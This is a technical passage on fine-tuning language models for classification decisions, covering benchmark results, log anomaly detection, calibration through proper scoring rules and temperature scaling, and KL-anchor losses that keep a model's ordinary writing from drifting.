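Qwen3-0.6B had much more to gain from training.

| Training mixture | Banking77 | JevBench | JevBench ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2% | 56.7% | 0.278 |
| Intent | 64.0% | 53.7% | 0.204 |
| Reasoning 9k | 60.4% | 55.0% | 0.118 |
| Reasoning 21k | 60.1% | 58.0% | 0.104 |
| Reasoning 30k | 59.4% | 58.9% | 0.088 |
| Reasoning and long texts | 60.5% | 58.0% | 0.118 |

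Training nearly tripled accuracy on Banking77. Part of the reason seems to be that the original model could barely use a long numbered list. On CLINC150, which has 151 options, its loss was 6.91, worse than the log(151), or 5.02, it would have gotten by giving every option the same probability. After training on the 9,000-question mixture, which includes 1,000 CLINC150 questions, the model's loss on held-out CLINC150 questions was 0.91.

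JevBench accuracy hardly changed, ranging from 53.7% to 58.9%, and no run differed from the original by more than chance could explain. The trained 0.6B model therefore sorts bank messages far better than the original but still does poorly on most other decisions. Without any fine-tuning, the 4B model sorts those messages more accurately than the trained 0.6B model.

### Results on outside datasets

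Geuter and colleagues trained on far more varied data, and their models improved by 8 to 16 points on OpenDecisions. They built that test themselves and used the same code to generate some of its questions and some of the training questions. The two sets otherwise differ a good deal. The closest training question to a typical OpenDecisions question scores 0.24 on a scale of word overlap where 1 means identical wording, compared with 0.56 for a typical held-out training question.

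The seven public decision datasets are a stricter test because the team did not build them. The largest has 7,800 questions that the makers of the decision model decider prepared from 29 classification tasks. Another consists of examples that TypeSafe published for Jev.

The table shows accuracy averaged over the seven datasets. The fifth column leaves out CB, which has only 56 questions.

| Model | Untrained | Fine-tuned | Change | Change without CB | Change on the 29 decider tasks |
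|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 88.4% | 88.2% | −0.2 | +1.0 | +0.4 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 88.3% | 89.4% | +1.1 | +0.7 | +1.2 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 87.8% | 86.3% | −1.5 | +0.6 | +0.6 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 76.8% | 85.0% | +8.2 | +8.1 | +5.5 |

Gemma 4 12B appears to get worse only because it lost eight of the 56 CB questions. Without CB, all four models improve, but the three larger ones gain a point or less, compared with 8 to 10 points on OpenDecisions.

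The larger models may have had little room to improve. Before fine-tuning, Gemma 4 31B already scored 92.8% on one of the seven datasets and more than 95% on two others, and some of its remaining errors are probably due to disputed labels. OpenDecisions gives far more weight to hard questions than these datasets do, so a developer with hard decisions may benefit more than the averages suggest, but the seven datasets provide no evidence of this.

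The 4B model's gain is large and appears on six of the seven datasets. On WANLI, a set of sentence pairs, its accuracy rose from 63.7% to 77.0%, though the training data includes sentence pairs from another dataset. The 29 decider tasks are a fairer test because they are new to the model. But the training data still gives the model an advantage on them, because most of that data comes from 79 other tasks in the same project.

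The exception is TypeSafe's examples, where accuracy fell from 80.7% to 75.1% for the 4B model and from 84.9% to 80.8% for Gemma 4 12B. The reference answers come from strong language models, so a lower score means less agreement with those models, not necessarily worse decisions. Developers whose decisions resemble Jev's examples should still compare both versions before switching to the fine-tuned one.

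The 4B model also improved on the public JevBench questions, from 80.1% to 85.7%, while none of the mixtures in the five-mixture experiment raised the same base model's score. The most likely reason is the data. Geuter and colleagues used more than 20 times as many questions as the best of those mixtures, covered many more kinds of task, and took many of their targets from a teacher model that reasons before it answers. The two teams also used different prompts and training methods, so we can't tell from this comparison which difference mattered.

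### The sealed JevBench questions

Questions that nobody outside the benchmark has seen are the best protection against a model that has memorized the test. Li and Wagle list official scores from late September that include accuracy on 308 such "sealed" JevBench questions.

Jev scores 50 points lower on the sealed questions than on the public ones, and SemIf, which no one trained for decisions, scores 55 points lower. The sealed questions must therefore be much harder or marked more strictly, so Jev's drop is not good evidence that its makers trained on the public questions.

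The makers probably added them later. Version 1.2 from Benchmark Heaven had 303 unreleased questions. Jev scored 90.4 for intelligence on that version, so it is very unlikely to have missed most of those questions.

Two systems score about five points below guessing (29.3%) on the sealed set. Tempting wrong options could cause this, as could the benchmark's rule of marking uncertain yes/no answers wrong. The sealed score is therefore a poor estimate of how often a model would be right in practice, and is more useful for comparing systems.

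| System | Base model | Fine-tuned? | Public | Sealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemIf | Qwen3.5-4B | no | 81.0% | 26.3% |
| open-alternative-jev | Qwen3.5-4B | no | 74.0% | 24.4% |
| reflex 4B | Qwen3.5-4B | yes | 79.2% | 28.2% |
| JevK5 v0.2 | Qwen3.5-4B | yes | 85.3% | 33.1% |
| Hopper | Qwen3.5-4B | yes | 82.3% | 34.1% |
| decider-4b v2 | Qwen3.5-4B-Base | yes | 83.5% | 34.7% |
| Imajev-4B | Qwen3.5-4B | yes | 86.1% | 37.0% |
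| Plumb-4B | Qwen3.5-4B (from JevK5) | yes | 89.6% | 38.0% |
| Cygnet | Gemma 4 12B | no | 87.9% | 33.8% |
| Winnow-12B | Gemma 4 12B | yes | 85.7% | 33.1% |

The six fine-tuned 4B systems average 84.3% on the public questions and 34.2% on the sealed ones, while the two untrained 4B systems average 77.5% and 25.4%. The fine-tuned systems lead by about seven points on the public questions and nine on the sealed ones. If their lead came from memorizing public questions, it should have shrunk on the sealed set. Each sealed score has a margin of error of about five points, so the lead over SemIf is clear for Plumb-4B and Imajev-4B but not for reflex.

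Fine-tuning brought no visible gain at 12B, since Winnow-12B scores slightly below the untrained Cygnet on both sets. Geuter and colleagues found a similar pattern on their seven datasets, where the 4B model gained a lot and the larger ones very little.

Sealed questions can still resemble training questions. *P(Yes)* (2026), a paper on improving decision models with extra computation, reports that two language models wrote the hard public questions and checked each other's labels. If language models also wrote the sealed questions, a system trained on questions written by language models may have an advantage that it would not have on real tickets.

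### A specialized domain: computer logs

Deciding whether a computer's activity log shows a fault or an attack takes knowledge that most general training data lacks. *Lev-3B* (Betthauser, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a small model trained at Cisco for such decisions. The team started from an IBM model with three billion weights that had not been instruction-tuned, and trained it in two stages.

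The first stage used about 14,000 requests in ordinary language, such as classifying news, reviews and bank messages, and no logs. The second stage used 40,251 examples from three sources:

- 7,566 examples ask whether a stretch of log from one of three supercomputers is normal or anomalous.
- 3,945 ask which of 130 attack techniques a security log shows. They come from 544 real records and 771 that GPT-5.5 wrote, each used three times.
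- 28,740 ask about other logs, for instance why a software build failed. These have no direct connection to either test.

To test transfer, the team kept some sources out of every stage. These were HDFS, a file system whose logs look quite different from a supercomputer's, and 18 kinds of security log.

The table reports F1 for anomaly detection, which runs from 0 to 100 and is high only if a model finds most anomalies and raises few false alarms. For attack techniques, it reports accuracy, and guessing would score 0.8%. The scores for GPT-5.6 Sol on Spirit and HDFS come from a 10% sample.

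| Model | Spirit (a training supercomputer), F1 | HDFS (excluded), F1 | Attack techniques, familiar logs | Attack techniques, excluded logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 18.0 | 9.1 | 4.5% | 8.4% |
| First stage, then anomalies | 91.8 | 31.2 | 4.5% | 5.1% |
| First stage, then anomalies and attacks | 77.5 | 25.3 | 35.8% | 34.3% |
| Lev-3B (first stage, then all log data) | 88.3 | 43.3 | 35.1% | 42.1% |
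| All log data, no first stage | 86.0 | 11.8 | 29.1% | 28.1% |
| Jev | 18.1 | 5.7 | 24.6% | 32.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, given five examples | 26.1 | 14.2 | 45.5% | 56.2% |

The first stage of training, on general decisions, did little for decisions about logs. After it, the model was about as good as Jev on Spirit and very poor at naming attack techniques. Training on anomalies then made the model excellent at detecting them in Spirit but did not improve its naming of attack techniques, although both tasks use logs. When the team added attack data, the model learned to name the techniques, but its score on Spirit fell by 14 points.

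The first stage seemed to help on excluded sources. Training on the log data alone gave nearly the same score on Spirit as the full recipe, but far lower scores on HDFS and on new kinds of security log. The questions about other logs also raised F1 on HDFS from 25.3 to 43.3. Each version was trained only once, and the excluded security logs contain only 178 records, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

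Lev-3B's advantage on HDFS also depends on the measure, and it has no lead over the best general-purpose service when we compare how well they rank sessions. F1 counts an alarm whenever the probability of an anomaly is above 0.5. The ranking measure takes one anomalous and one normal session at random and checks which gets the higher probability of an anomaly. Lev-3B ranks the anomalous one higher 75% of the time, and the version trained only on log data does so 72% of the time. OpenAI's Decisions API does so about 80% of the time without any examples.

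Betthauser and colleagues also varied how much the test data differed from the training data. They trained separate versions on anomalies from two supercomputers and tested them on another system. On a third supercomputer, F1 was between 61 and 95. On HDFS it was 33, because the model found only 20% of the anomalies, although all its alarms were correct.

Lev-3B also misses many anomalies on HDFS, often with high confidence. It gave "normal" a probability of at least 0.9 for 2,105 anomalous sessions, but called only 84 normal sessions anomalous with that much confidence. After scaling with a temperature fitted on other sources, 1,912 of the missed anomalies were still at or above 0.9. A company that had people review only the sessions the model was unsure about would never check these anomalies. Changing the threshold does not easily fix this, because the best threshold for the three supercomputers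 lowered F1 on HDFS from 43.3 to 28.4.

Fine-tuning adds security knowledge less easily than skill with a particular log. GPT-5.6 Sol, with no training on these sources, beat Lev-3B by 14 points on the security logs excluded from training. A version trained without the questions about other logs was more accurate than Jev only on techniques with at least ten real training records. On techniques with no real training records, Jev got 22.2% right and this version got 11.1%. Examples that GPT-5.5 wrote raised accuracy by 4.5 points on familiar logs but did not help on excluded ones.

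### Format, domain and ability

Fine-tuning can improve how a model handles the question format, its knowledge of a particular domain, or its ability to work out harder answers. Li and Wagle tested the same untrained Qwen3.5-4B on the six standard exams and question sets that Geuter and colleagues used, but with a different prompt and numbered options, which helps separate these improvements. If their readout already reaches a given score without training, the model had the ability and lacked only a suitable format.

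| Exam | Letter readout, untrained | Numbered readout, untrained | Letter readout, fine-tuned | Exam's training questions in the fine-tuning data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 69.8% | 77.1% | 78.1% | yes |
| WinoGrande | 63.4% | 66.2% | 77.8% | yes |
| MMLU-Pro | 41.3% | 47.1% | 56.6% | no |

The eight-point gain on MMLU comes almost entirely from the format, since the numbered readout comes within a point of the fine-tuned result without training. The two teams drew separate samples of questions, but the samples are large enough for a rough comparison. A developer who sees such a gain should try another prompt before training.

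On WinoGrande, a dataset of questions about who or what a pronoun refers to, most of the gain remains after accounting for format. The fine-tuned model had been trained on questions from the same dataset, so this is a domain gain, like those on Banking77 and the supercomputer logs. Domain gains are the largest and most dependable, but they shrink as new data becomes less like the training data.

MMLU-Pro provides the best evidence of improved ability. The fine-tuned model beat the numbered readout by more than nine points, with a margin of error of about five, on an exam whose questions were not in its training data. The exam is closely related to MMLU, so some of the gain may come from familiarity. The model may also have learned to answer some questions immediately that its teacher could answer only by reasoning. None of the five mixtures without a teacher raised MMLU-Pro above 48.0%, or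 improved the 4B model's score on the hard JevBench questions.

Gemma 4 31B gained only 2.9 points on MMLU-Pro after fine-tuning, about what chance could produce. Most of its improvement on OpenDecisions therefore probably came from learning domain skills, such as handling counting traps and policy rules. For a large model, general fine-tuning will probably help little with a kind of decision missing from the training data, and a developer would do better to collect examples of that decision.

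## Does fine-tuning make the probabilities better calibrated?

Fine-tuning usually makes an overconfident model better calibrated if the training penalizes wrong probabilities, and helps much less if it only rewards right answers. Even with such a penalty, the fine-tuned model often needs temperature scaling afterwards. If a model is already well calibrated, fine-tuning can make its calibration worse. The mixtures that Li and Wagle tested raised the expected calibration error (ECE) of Qwen3.5-4B but lowered that of the badly calibrated Qwen3-0.6B.

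### Why cross-entropy should help

Supervised fine-tuning minimizes cross-entropy. When each question has one labeled answer, this is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that answer. Suppose that 70% of tickets of a certain kind need a reply today, and that nothing in the text shows which ones. If the model gives "yes" a probability of p, its expected loss and the slope of that loss are:

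```
L(p)  = −0.7 × log(p) − 0.3 × log(1 − p)
L'(p) = −0.7 / p + 0.3 / (1 − p)
```

The slope is zero when 0.7 × (1 − p) = 0.3 × p, which gives p = 0.7.

| Probability of "yes" | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.693 |
| **0.70** | **0.611** |
| 0.90 | 0.765 |
| 0.99 | 1.389 |

The same calculation works for any true probability. A loss is a *proper scoring rule* if no stated probability has a lower expected loss than the true one. *L2-Regularized Empirical Risk Minimization Guarantees Small Smooth Calibration Error* (2025) defines the term this way for yes/no labels and gives cross-entropy and the squared loss behind the Brier score as examples. The two differ mainly in how they penalize confident mistakes, since the squared loss has a maximum while cross-entropy grows without limit as the probability of the right answer approaches zero.

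The labels can be "yes" or "no" instead of probabilities. If 70 of 100 such tickets are labeled "yes" and 30 are labeled "no", the average loss over them is L(p), so training still moves the model's probability of "yes" toward 0.7.

A reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one is not a proper scoring rule, and it pushes the model toward certainty. Reinforcement learning can use a proper scoring rule as the reward instead. According to Brom, the code for the open decision model Laya does this and adds cross-entropy. Antunes, Schmith and colleagues (2026) argue in *Narrow Decision Models* that reinforcement learning is unnecessary when the right answers are known. Minimizing the scoring rule directly has the same optimum and avoids the random variation that comes from sampling answers.

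### Why it can fail in practice

The derivation assumes unlimited data and a model that can give any probability to any ticket. Real models come from a limited family, and *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (2023) points out that the member with the lowest loss can be badly calibrated even when another is perfectly calibrated.

A large model trained on few labels has the opposite problem. It can memorize 32 tickets, and its training loss is then lowest when it gives every known answer a probability of 1. It may be just as certain about new tickets, where it is sometimes wrong.

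A falling loss on new questions doesn't guarantee better calibration either. Suppose the answer to half of a set of yes/no questions is "yes", and a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.50 on every question. It is perfectly calibrated, with a loss of 0.693. After training, it is right 90% of the time but 99% confident in every answer. Its loss has fallen to 0.470, but its ECE has risen from 0 to 0.09. *On Calibration in Multi-Distribution Learning* (2024) splits the expected loss into calibration error and *refinement error*, which is high when a model can't tell the cases apart. The loss fell in this example because refinement error fell by more than calibration error rose.

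A change in how common each answer is also upsets calibration. Suppose a company trains on equal numbers of urgent and ordinary tickets, but 5% of its real tickets are urgent. If the model gives a ticket a 0.80 probability of being urgent, the ticket's odds are 4 to 1 in the training data. In real use, the overall odds of urgency are 1 to 19 instead of 1 to 1, so this ticket's odds are 4 to 19, a probability of 0.17. A temperature can't make this correction, because it multiplies the log odds by a constant, whereas the correction subtracts log 19 from every ticket's log odds.

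The texts can also change. *JEV versus LLMs* warns that calibration may not carry over to other texts, and that warning applies equally to fine-tuned models.

### Supervised training against reinforcement learning

Yaldiz and colleagues at Amazon compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers. They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, using LoRA and 500 labeled examples for each of two tasks. The first task was answering multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge (CommonsenseQA), and the second was judging whether a message is safe (OpenAI's moderation dataset). They also tested the models on OpenBookQA and XSTest, two similar datasets not used in training.

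For reinforcement learning, they use GRPO, which samples 32 replies to a question and makes the ones with above-average rewards more likely. Each number in the table is an average over the three models and its column's two datasets. The last row shows the results of their own method.

| Training | Accuracy, training datasets | ECE, training datasets | Accuracy, other datasets | ECE, other datasets |
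|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.2% | 0.209 | 83.0% | 0.156 |
| Supervised | 81.4% | 0.058 | 85.0% | 0.068 |
| Reinforcement learning | 84.1% | 0.150 | 87.9% | 0.115 |
| Reinforcement learning with a calibration loss | 83.6% | 0.104 | 89.0% | 0.066 |

Supervised training cut the expected calibration error (ECE) by more than half, including on the datasets left out of training. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy more but left most confidence values close to 1, so it lowered ECE mainly by making the model right more often.

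The accuracy comparison is not quite fair, because only the models trained with reinforcement learning wrote out their reasoning before answering. Yaldiz and colleagues also used results on the test data to choose which version of each trained model to report, which makes all the trained models look better than they are.

Reasoning also accounts for much of the overconfidence. When the team sampled 64 replies per question from the models before training, at least 94% of the replies gave the final answer a probability above 0.99. Reinforcement learning therefore had almost no cautious replies to reward. When the team replaced the model's reasoning with reasoning that led to a different answer, the model switched to that answer at least 92% of the time, again with a probability close to 1. The probability reflects how clearly the written reasoning points to an answer, and is weak evidence that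 the answer is right. The study didn't test this kind of reinforcement learning without written reasoning, so it can't show how much of the overconfidence comes from the reward alone.

### Adding calibration to the reward

The remedy leaves the reward unchanged and adds a cross-entropy loss on the final answer token. The target for this loss is a probability of 1 for the model's answer if it is right, and an even split over all the options if it is wrong. Ordinary reinforcement learning still trains the reasoning but no longer affects the answer token.

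This loss is not a proper scoring rule. With K options, if the model's answer is right with probability q, the average target for that answer is

```
q + (1 − q) / K
```

For a yes/no question with q = 0.70, the average target is 0.85, so even perfect training would leave the model overconfident. The design does keep the answer the reasoning led to as the most probable option.

Calibration also depends on the weight of the added loss. Increasing the weight from 0.001 to 0.005 lowered the smallest model's ECE from 0.160 to 0.043 on CommonsenseQA but raised it from 0.053 to 0.096 on OpenBookQA.

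A correction applied after training achieves a similar improvement with less compute. *Isotonic regression* replaces each confidence value with the accuracy observed at similar values in labeled examples, without reversing the order of any two values. On the moderation data, it lowered the average ECE of the ordinary reinforcement-trained models from 0.113 to 0.046, close to the 0.042 of supervised training. On XSTest, which supplied no labels for the correction, ECE fell from 0.153 to 0.085.

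The calibration loss also makes confidence better at separating right answers from wrong ones, which such a correction can't do. In a random pair of one right and one wrong answer from the moderation data, the right one had the higher confidence 71% of the time after ordinary reinforcement learning, 80% when the calibration loss was added, and 82% after supervised training.

Other methods do change the reward. In one, described in *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026), the model writes an answer and a confidence, and the reward combines correctness with a proper scoring rule for the confidence. The scoring rule would be a poor reward by itself, because a model could get a perfect Brier score by giving an answer it knows is wrong with a confidence of 0, while an honest answer at 70% would have an average penalty of 0.21. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence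 calibration* (2026) warns that even a combined reward can give the model an incentive to answer wrongly. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue mathematically that training for accuracy conflicts with training for calibration. Their method separates the two objectives, and on mathematics and programming tasks it was about as accurate as GRPO and much less overconfident.

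Supervised training on a fixed list of options doesn't have this loophole. The loss depends on the probability of the right option, so raising the probability of a wrong one can't reduce it.

### Fine-tuning with few labels, then calibrating

Many companies have only a few hundred labeled decisions. Estienne, Vera and colleagues (2026) tested this situation with Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2.5 7B in *Adapting Language Models to Produce Good Class Probabilities for Classification Tasks*. They used five classification datasets with 2 to 77 categories and 32 to 2,464 labeled examples.

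The paper measured the probabilities by cross-entropy on new examples, scaled so that a system that ignores the text and always returns each category's overall frequency scores 1. Lower is better. Without training, Llama scored 0.80 on movie reviews but 2.24 on Banking77, and Qwen scored 3.62 on Banking77. The Banking77 scores are very poor, but the readout scored the category names as text, and the paper's sample prompt doesn't list them. A numbered readout would probably do better.

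Fine-tuning with LoRA until the training loss stopped falling gave the fewest wrong decisions, but the probabilities were overconfident. Stopping earlier improved the probabilities and slightly increased the number of mistakes. To avoid this trade-off, Estienne and colleagues train in three stages:

1. They fine-tune the model on 70% of the labeled examples until the training loss stops falling.
2. They fit a temperature to this model's probabilities on the other 30%.
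3. They fine-tune the original model again, this time on all the examples, and apply the temperature from the second stage.

Fitting the temperature on the training examples would not help, because cross-entropy training has already calibrated the model on them. The fitted temperature is about 1, and Estienne and colleagues confirmed that it changes nothing. Without the third stage, the final model would be trained on only 70% of the labels. The method assumes that the final model, which has seen more examples, is about as overconfident as the first one.

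The three-stage method matched or beat every alternative on both decisions and probabilities, for both models on all five datasets. Both are small, older models. The test examples came from the same source as the training examples, so the results may be worse on texts from other sources.

The experiments also show that the right correction depends on whether the model has been fine-tuned. Without fine-tuning, a temperature was often not enough. The models needed a separate adjustment for each category as well:

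```
new score for category k = a × log(p_k) + b_k
```

Here *a* serves as a temperature, and b_k raises or lowers the score of category k by the same amount on every text. Adding b_k can correct a model that assigns some categories too much probability on average, as the log 19 does in the example of urgent tickets. After fine-tuning, the temperature alone worked best, presumably because the model had already learned how common each category was.

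With very few labels, this adjustment can make the probabilities about as good as fine-tuning does. It did so for Llama on 20 Newsgroups with 80 labels (four per category) and on Banking77 with 154 (two per category), though fine-tuning still led to better decisions.

### Training on known distributions

Labels only show which answer was right, so a model has to learn the probabilities from many examples. In *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026) instead used tasks where the exact probabilities are known. In each prompt, they asked for one random number from a named distribution, such as a normal distribution with a given mean. They trained 12 models with 0.6 to 27 billion weights on 24 kinds of distribution and tested them on 12 others.

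On new kinds of distribution, fine-tuning reduced the typical distance between the numbers a model produced and the requested distribution by a factor of two to four. The new kinds included one with four separate peaks, unlike any training example. The improvement persisted with reworded prompts.

Some of the skill carried over to ordinary language. Most models gave more varied answers when asked for things such as a random city or animal. The skill transferred less well to writing multiple-choice medical questions with the right answers spread evenly over A, B, C and D. The spread became more even for most models, but one version of the training made seven models write more questions in an unusable format. The training also made most models worse at arithmetic.

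In this study, "calibration" means matching a requested distribution. The results show that models can learn to spread their probability as a prompt specifies, which GPT-4o failed to do on the marble problems. The study did not test whether answers given 80% probability are right 80% of the time, so it is only indirect evidence for decisions such as routing tickets.

### Do soft targets help?

Baldelli and colleagues trained each model both on soft targets, which give the exact probability of every possible next token, and on hard targets, which are single numbers drawn from that distribution. With the same number of training steps, the results were statistically indistinguishable. Geuter and colleagues also found no measurable difference when they replaced soft targets with single right answers. This fits the theory, since many single answers average out to the soft target. Soft targets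 could still help when there are too few similar examples to average over, but neither study shows this.

Losses designed to improve calibration did little or no better than cross-entropy. Geuter and colleagues trained an output layer on a frozen Qwen3.5-4B with the Brier score, direct penalties for calibration error and several other losses. After temperature scaling, none lowered ECE by more than 0.01 compared with cross-entropy. Before scaling, *focal loss*, which gives less weight to questions the model already answers well, more than doubled the ECE, from 0.092 to 0.193. These tests changed only the output layer, so such losses might have a larger effect in training that changes the whole model.

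### How long to train

Calibration can start to decline while accuracy is still improving. Geuter and colleagues tracked the accuracy and calibration halves of the Capability score while training Gemma 4 31B, and fitted new temperatures at every checkpoint. The accuracy half rose from 78.3 after 400 steps to 83.1 after 2,400. The calibration half peaked at 94.2 after 1,500 steps and fell to 91.8 after 3,000. That drop is equivalent to an ECE increase of only about 0.01, but a developer who watches only accuracy would miss it.

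The best number of fine-tuning steps depends on the model. Qwen3.5-4B scored the same after 800 and 1,500 steps, so the team released the 800-step version. Cross-entropy on held-out decisions is a better guide to when to stop training than accuracy, because it reflects calibration as well as accuracy.

The full recipe had mixed effects on calibration. This table shows average ECE on six public decision datasets and on the six standard exams and question sets.

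| Model | Decisions, untrained | Decisions, fine-tuned | Exams, untrained | Exams, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.077 | 0.062 | 0.110 | 0.035 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.052 | 0.064 | 0.054 | 0.033 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.080 | 0.065 | 0.167 | 0.041 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.094 | 0.071 | 0.079 | 0.039 |

Fine-tuning improved calibration on the exams for all four models, by a factor of three for Gemma 4 31B. The training data includes questions from four of those exams, which probably helped. On the decision datasets, the improvements were much smaller, and Qwen3.6-27B's calibration got slightly worse.

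That decline is weak evidence that fine-tuning harms calibration. Three of the six decision datasets have fewer than 150 questions, so chance has a large effect on the average. A poorly fitting temperature also raised the untrained model's ECE on the same datasets by twice as much as fine-tuning did. The table does show that fine-tuning brings little improvement when a model is already fairly well calibrated.

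### A temperature, training or both?

An earlier version of the same recipe allows a direct comparison of the remedies. These are the ECEs of Gemma 4 31B on the hard Choice questions in OpenDecisions, calculated from its calibration scores:

| | No temperature | With a temperature |
|---|---|---|
| **Untrained** | 0.21 | 0.08 |
| **Fine-tuned** | 0.09 | 0.04 |

Fitting a temperature alone improved calibration about as much as fine-tuning alone, with far less compute. If a model's decisions are good enough but it is too confident, a developer should fit a temperature and leave the weights unchanged. If it also picks some options too often, a few hundred labels are enough to fit a separate adjustment for each option.

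Fine-tuning is the right remedy when too many decisions are wrong, or when wrong answers tend to have higher confidence than right ones. A temperature can't correct either problem. The training should use cross-entropy or another proper scoring rule, and the developer should then fit a temperature on decisions kept out of training. The released fine-tuned version of Gemma 4 31B still needs a temperature, though a much smaller one than the model needs without fine-tuning.

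The held-out decisions should come from the developer's own task, as with an untrained model. In the earlier version of the recipe, fitting temperatures on other questions lowered the fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B's Capability from 66.6 to 64.6.

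## What fine-tuning changes in the rest of the model, and how to limit it

Fine-tuning for decisions can also change how a model writes ordinary text, and measuring accuracy and calibration won't detect this. For example, a small model may give the right answer and then keep writing until it reaches the length limit. Li and Wagle largely prevent this with *KL anchors*, which penalize the model during training for moving away from its original predictions. A company that only reads option probabilities from the tuned model usually doesn't need them.

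Researchers first saw such side effects in models trained to write labels. *Two-stage LLM Fine-tuning with Less Specialization and More Generalization* (2022) describes a model tuned to answer "True" or "False". After 300 training steps, 90% of its answers to trivia questions were also one of those two words. *Unveiling the Generalization Power of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2024) found that models tuned on classification mostly wrote category labels when asked for longer text. Training a model for a decision readout changes its writing less directly, because the readout doesn't require it to write anything.

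### Why a loss on the options leaves the rest free

The usual decision loss depends only on how the model divides its probability among the options. Suppose the right answer to a two-option question is option 2. The table shows a model's probabilities after the opening `Best answer: [` before fine-tuning, and the probabilities for two models that fine-tuning could produce from it.

| Model | "1" | "2" | Everything else | Option 2 after normalization | Loss |
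|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 1.10 |
| Tuned model A | 0.09 | 0.81 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| Tuned model B | 0.001 | 0.009 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.11 |

Models A and B make the same decision with the same confidence, so they have the same loss, but model B would almost never write a valid answer.

The loss also does not cover other positions in the text, such as the start of the reply or the point after the answer. But the model uses the same weights at every position, so a change that improves the decision also changes the predictions at those other positions. *Entropy-KL Divergence-based Token Masking* (2026) reports this effect in ordinary fine-tuning. The model's predictions for tokens left out of the loss still drifted, so the paper's method adds a penalty for that drift.

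Long training can do severe damage. In *CLSGen*, Yoon, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model for yes/no classification through an added output layer, and regularly asked it to write answers in a fixed format. From the start of training, the written answers agreed less and less with the classifications. After the eleventh pass through the data, the model produced almost nothing usable, and two passes later it wrote strings of meaningless syllables.

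### The tree loss

Li and Wagle want training to change only the model's preferences among the options. An ordinary loss on the written answer would also reward the model for moving more probability onto the labels as a whole. They avoid this by normalizing at each node of the suffix tree, the branching structure of tokens that spell out the numbered labels:

```
m(v)      = total probability of the valid tokens at node v
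q(k)      = product over the tokens of suffix k of
            p(token) / m(node where the token is chosen)
tree loss = −log q(right option)
```

In the two-option example, the valid tokens at the first node are "1" and "2", so the original model's *q* for option 2 is 0.30/0.90, or 0.33. After "2", the closing bracket is the only valid token, so its *q* is 1 and it adds nothing to the loss.

The calculation uses only the nodes on the path to the right option. For option 12 in a list of 151, those are the choice of "1", the choice of "2" and the closing bracket. One run of the model covers them all, which makes training on long lists practical. When the trained model makes decisions, the software uses the plain suffix probabilities instead. The two calculations give the same result if all the probability at every node is on valid tokens.

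### The three anchors

The tree loss alone would accept model B. Li and Wagle therefore add three penalties based on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far a distribution *p* has moved from the original distribution *p0*:

```
KL = sum over all tokens w of p0(w) × log(p0(w) / p(w))
```

It is zero if the two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. Each anchor applies it to a different part of the model's predictions:

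- **Answer mass.** This anchor compares the total probability of the valid tokens at a node with its original value, which prevents the model from abandoning the labels. Model A has a penalty of zero because its total is still 0.90. For model B, the penalty is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.01) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.99), or 3.82.
- **Invalid tokens.** This anchor compares how the model divides the remaining probability, which prevents changes in what it would write instead of a label. Suppose the original gives 0.08 to "none" and 0.02 to a question mark. If training swaps these two numbers, the answer mass stays the same, but this penalty is 0.83.
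- **Start and end of the answer.** This anchor compares the full next-token distributions at the start of the reply and just after the closing bracket, so that the model begins and ends its answers as before. If the probability of ending the reply after the bracket falls from 0.98 to 0.40, the penalty is 0.81 (counting all other tokens as one).

The training objective combines them, with a weight λ that sets the strength of the anchors:

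```
total loss = tree loss + λ × (sum of the three anchors)
```

The first two anchors apply to every node on the right option's path and to up to three randomly chosen nodes elsewhere in the tree. Before training, the software saves the original model's probabilities for the 64 most probable tokens at each anchored point and combines the rest into one number, so it doesn't need to keep a second copy of the model in memory. The extra nodes still make training take about 2.25 times as long as it would without anchors.

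### What happens without anchors

To find out how strong the anchors must be, Li and Wagle trained Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3-0.6B with λ set to 1, 0.1, 0.01 and 0. They trained on the mixture of 12,000 intent, reasoning and long-document questions, using both LoRA and full training, which updates all the weights.

They also let each model write its answer to the 231 public JevBench questions, starting from the same opening, with a limit of 32 tokens. For the 4B model, the "runaway" column counts answers with any text after the closing bracket. For the 0.6B model, it counts only answers that reached the limit, because even the untrained version wrote text after the bracket on 219 questions, though it always stopped before the limit.

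The last column is based on 560 ordinary chat replies. The first number is how many ended within 1,024 tokens before fine-tuning but not after, and the second is how many did so after fine-tuning but not before.

| Model and training | λ | JevBench | ECE | Banking77 | Runaway answers | Chat replies: newly endless / newly ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **4B**, untrained | – | 81.4% | 0.057 | 69.0% | 0 | – |
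| Full | 1 | 80.1% | 0.070 | 75.2% | 0 | 20 / 20 |
| Full | 0.1 | 79.7% | 0.086 | 74.4% | 0 | 13 / 20 |
| Full | 0.01 | 79.7% | 0.091 | 74.9% | 1 | 16 / 17 |
| Full | 0 | 79.7% | 0.084 | 74.2% | 69 | 19 / 21 |
| LoRA | 1 | 84.0% | 0.050 | 75.4% | 0 | 15 / 23 |
| LoRA | 0.1 | 82.7% | 0.059 | 74.7% | 0 | 16 / 22 |
| LoRA | 0.01 | 79.2% | 0.081 | 74.1% | 2 | 12 / 22 |
| LoRA | 0 | 82.3% | 0.070 | 73.6% | 9 | 16 / 23 |
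| **0.6B**, untrained | – | 56.7% | 0.278 | 22.2% | 0 | – |
| Full | 1 | 58.0% | 0.118 | 60.5% | 1 | 7 / 1 |
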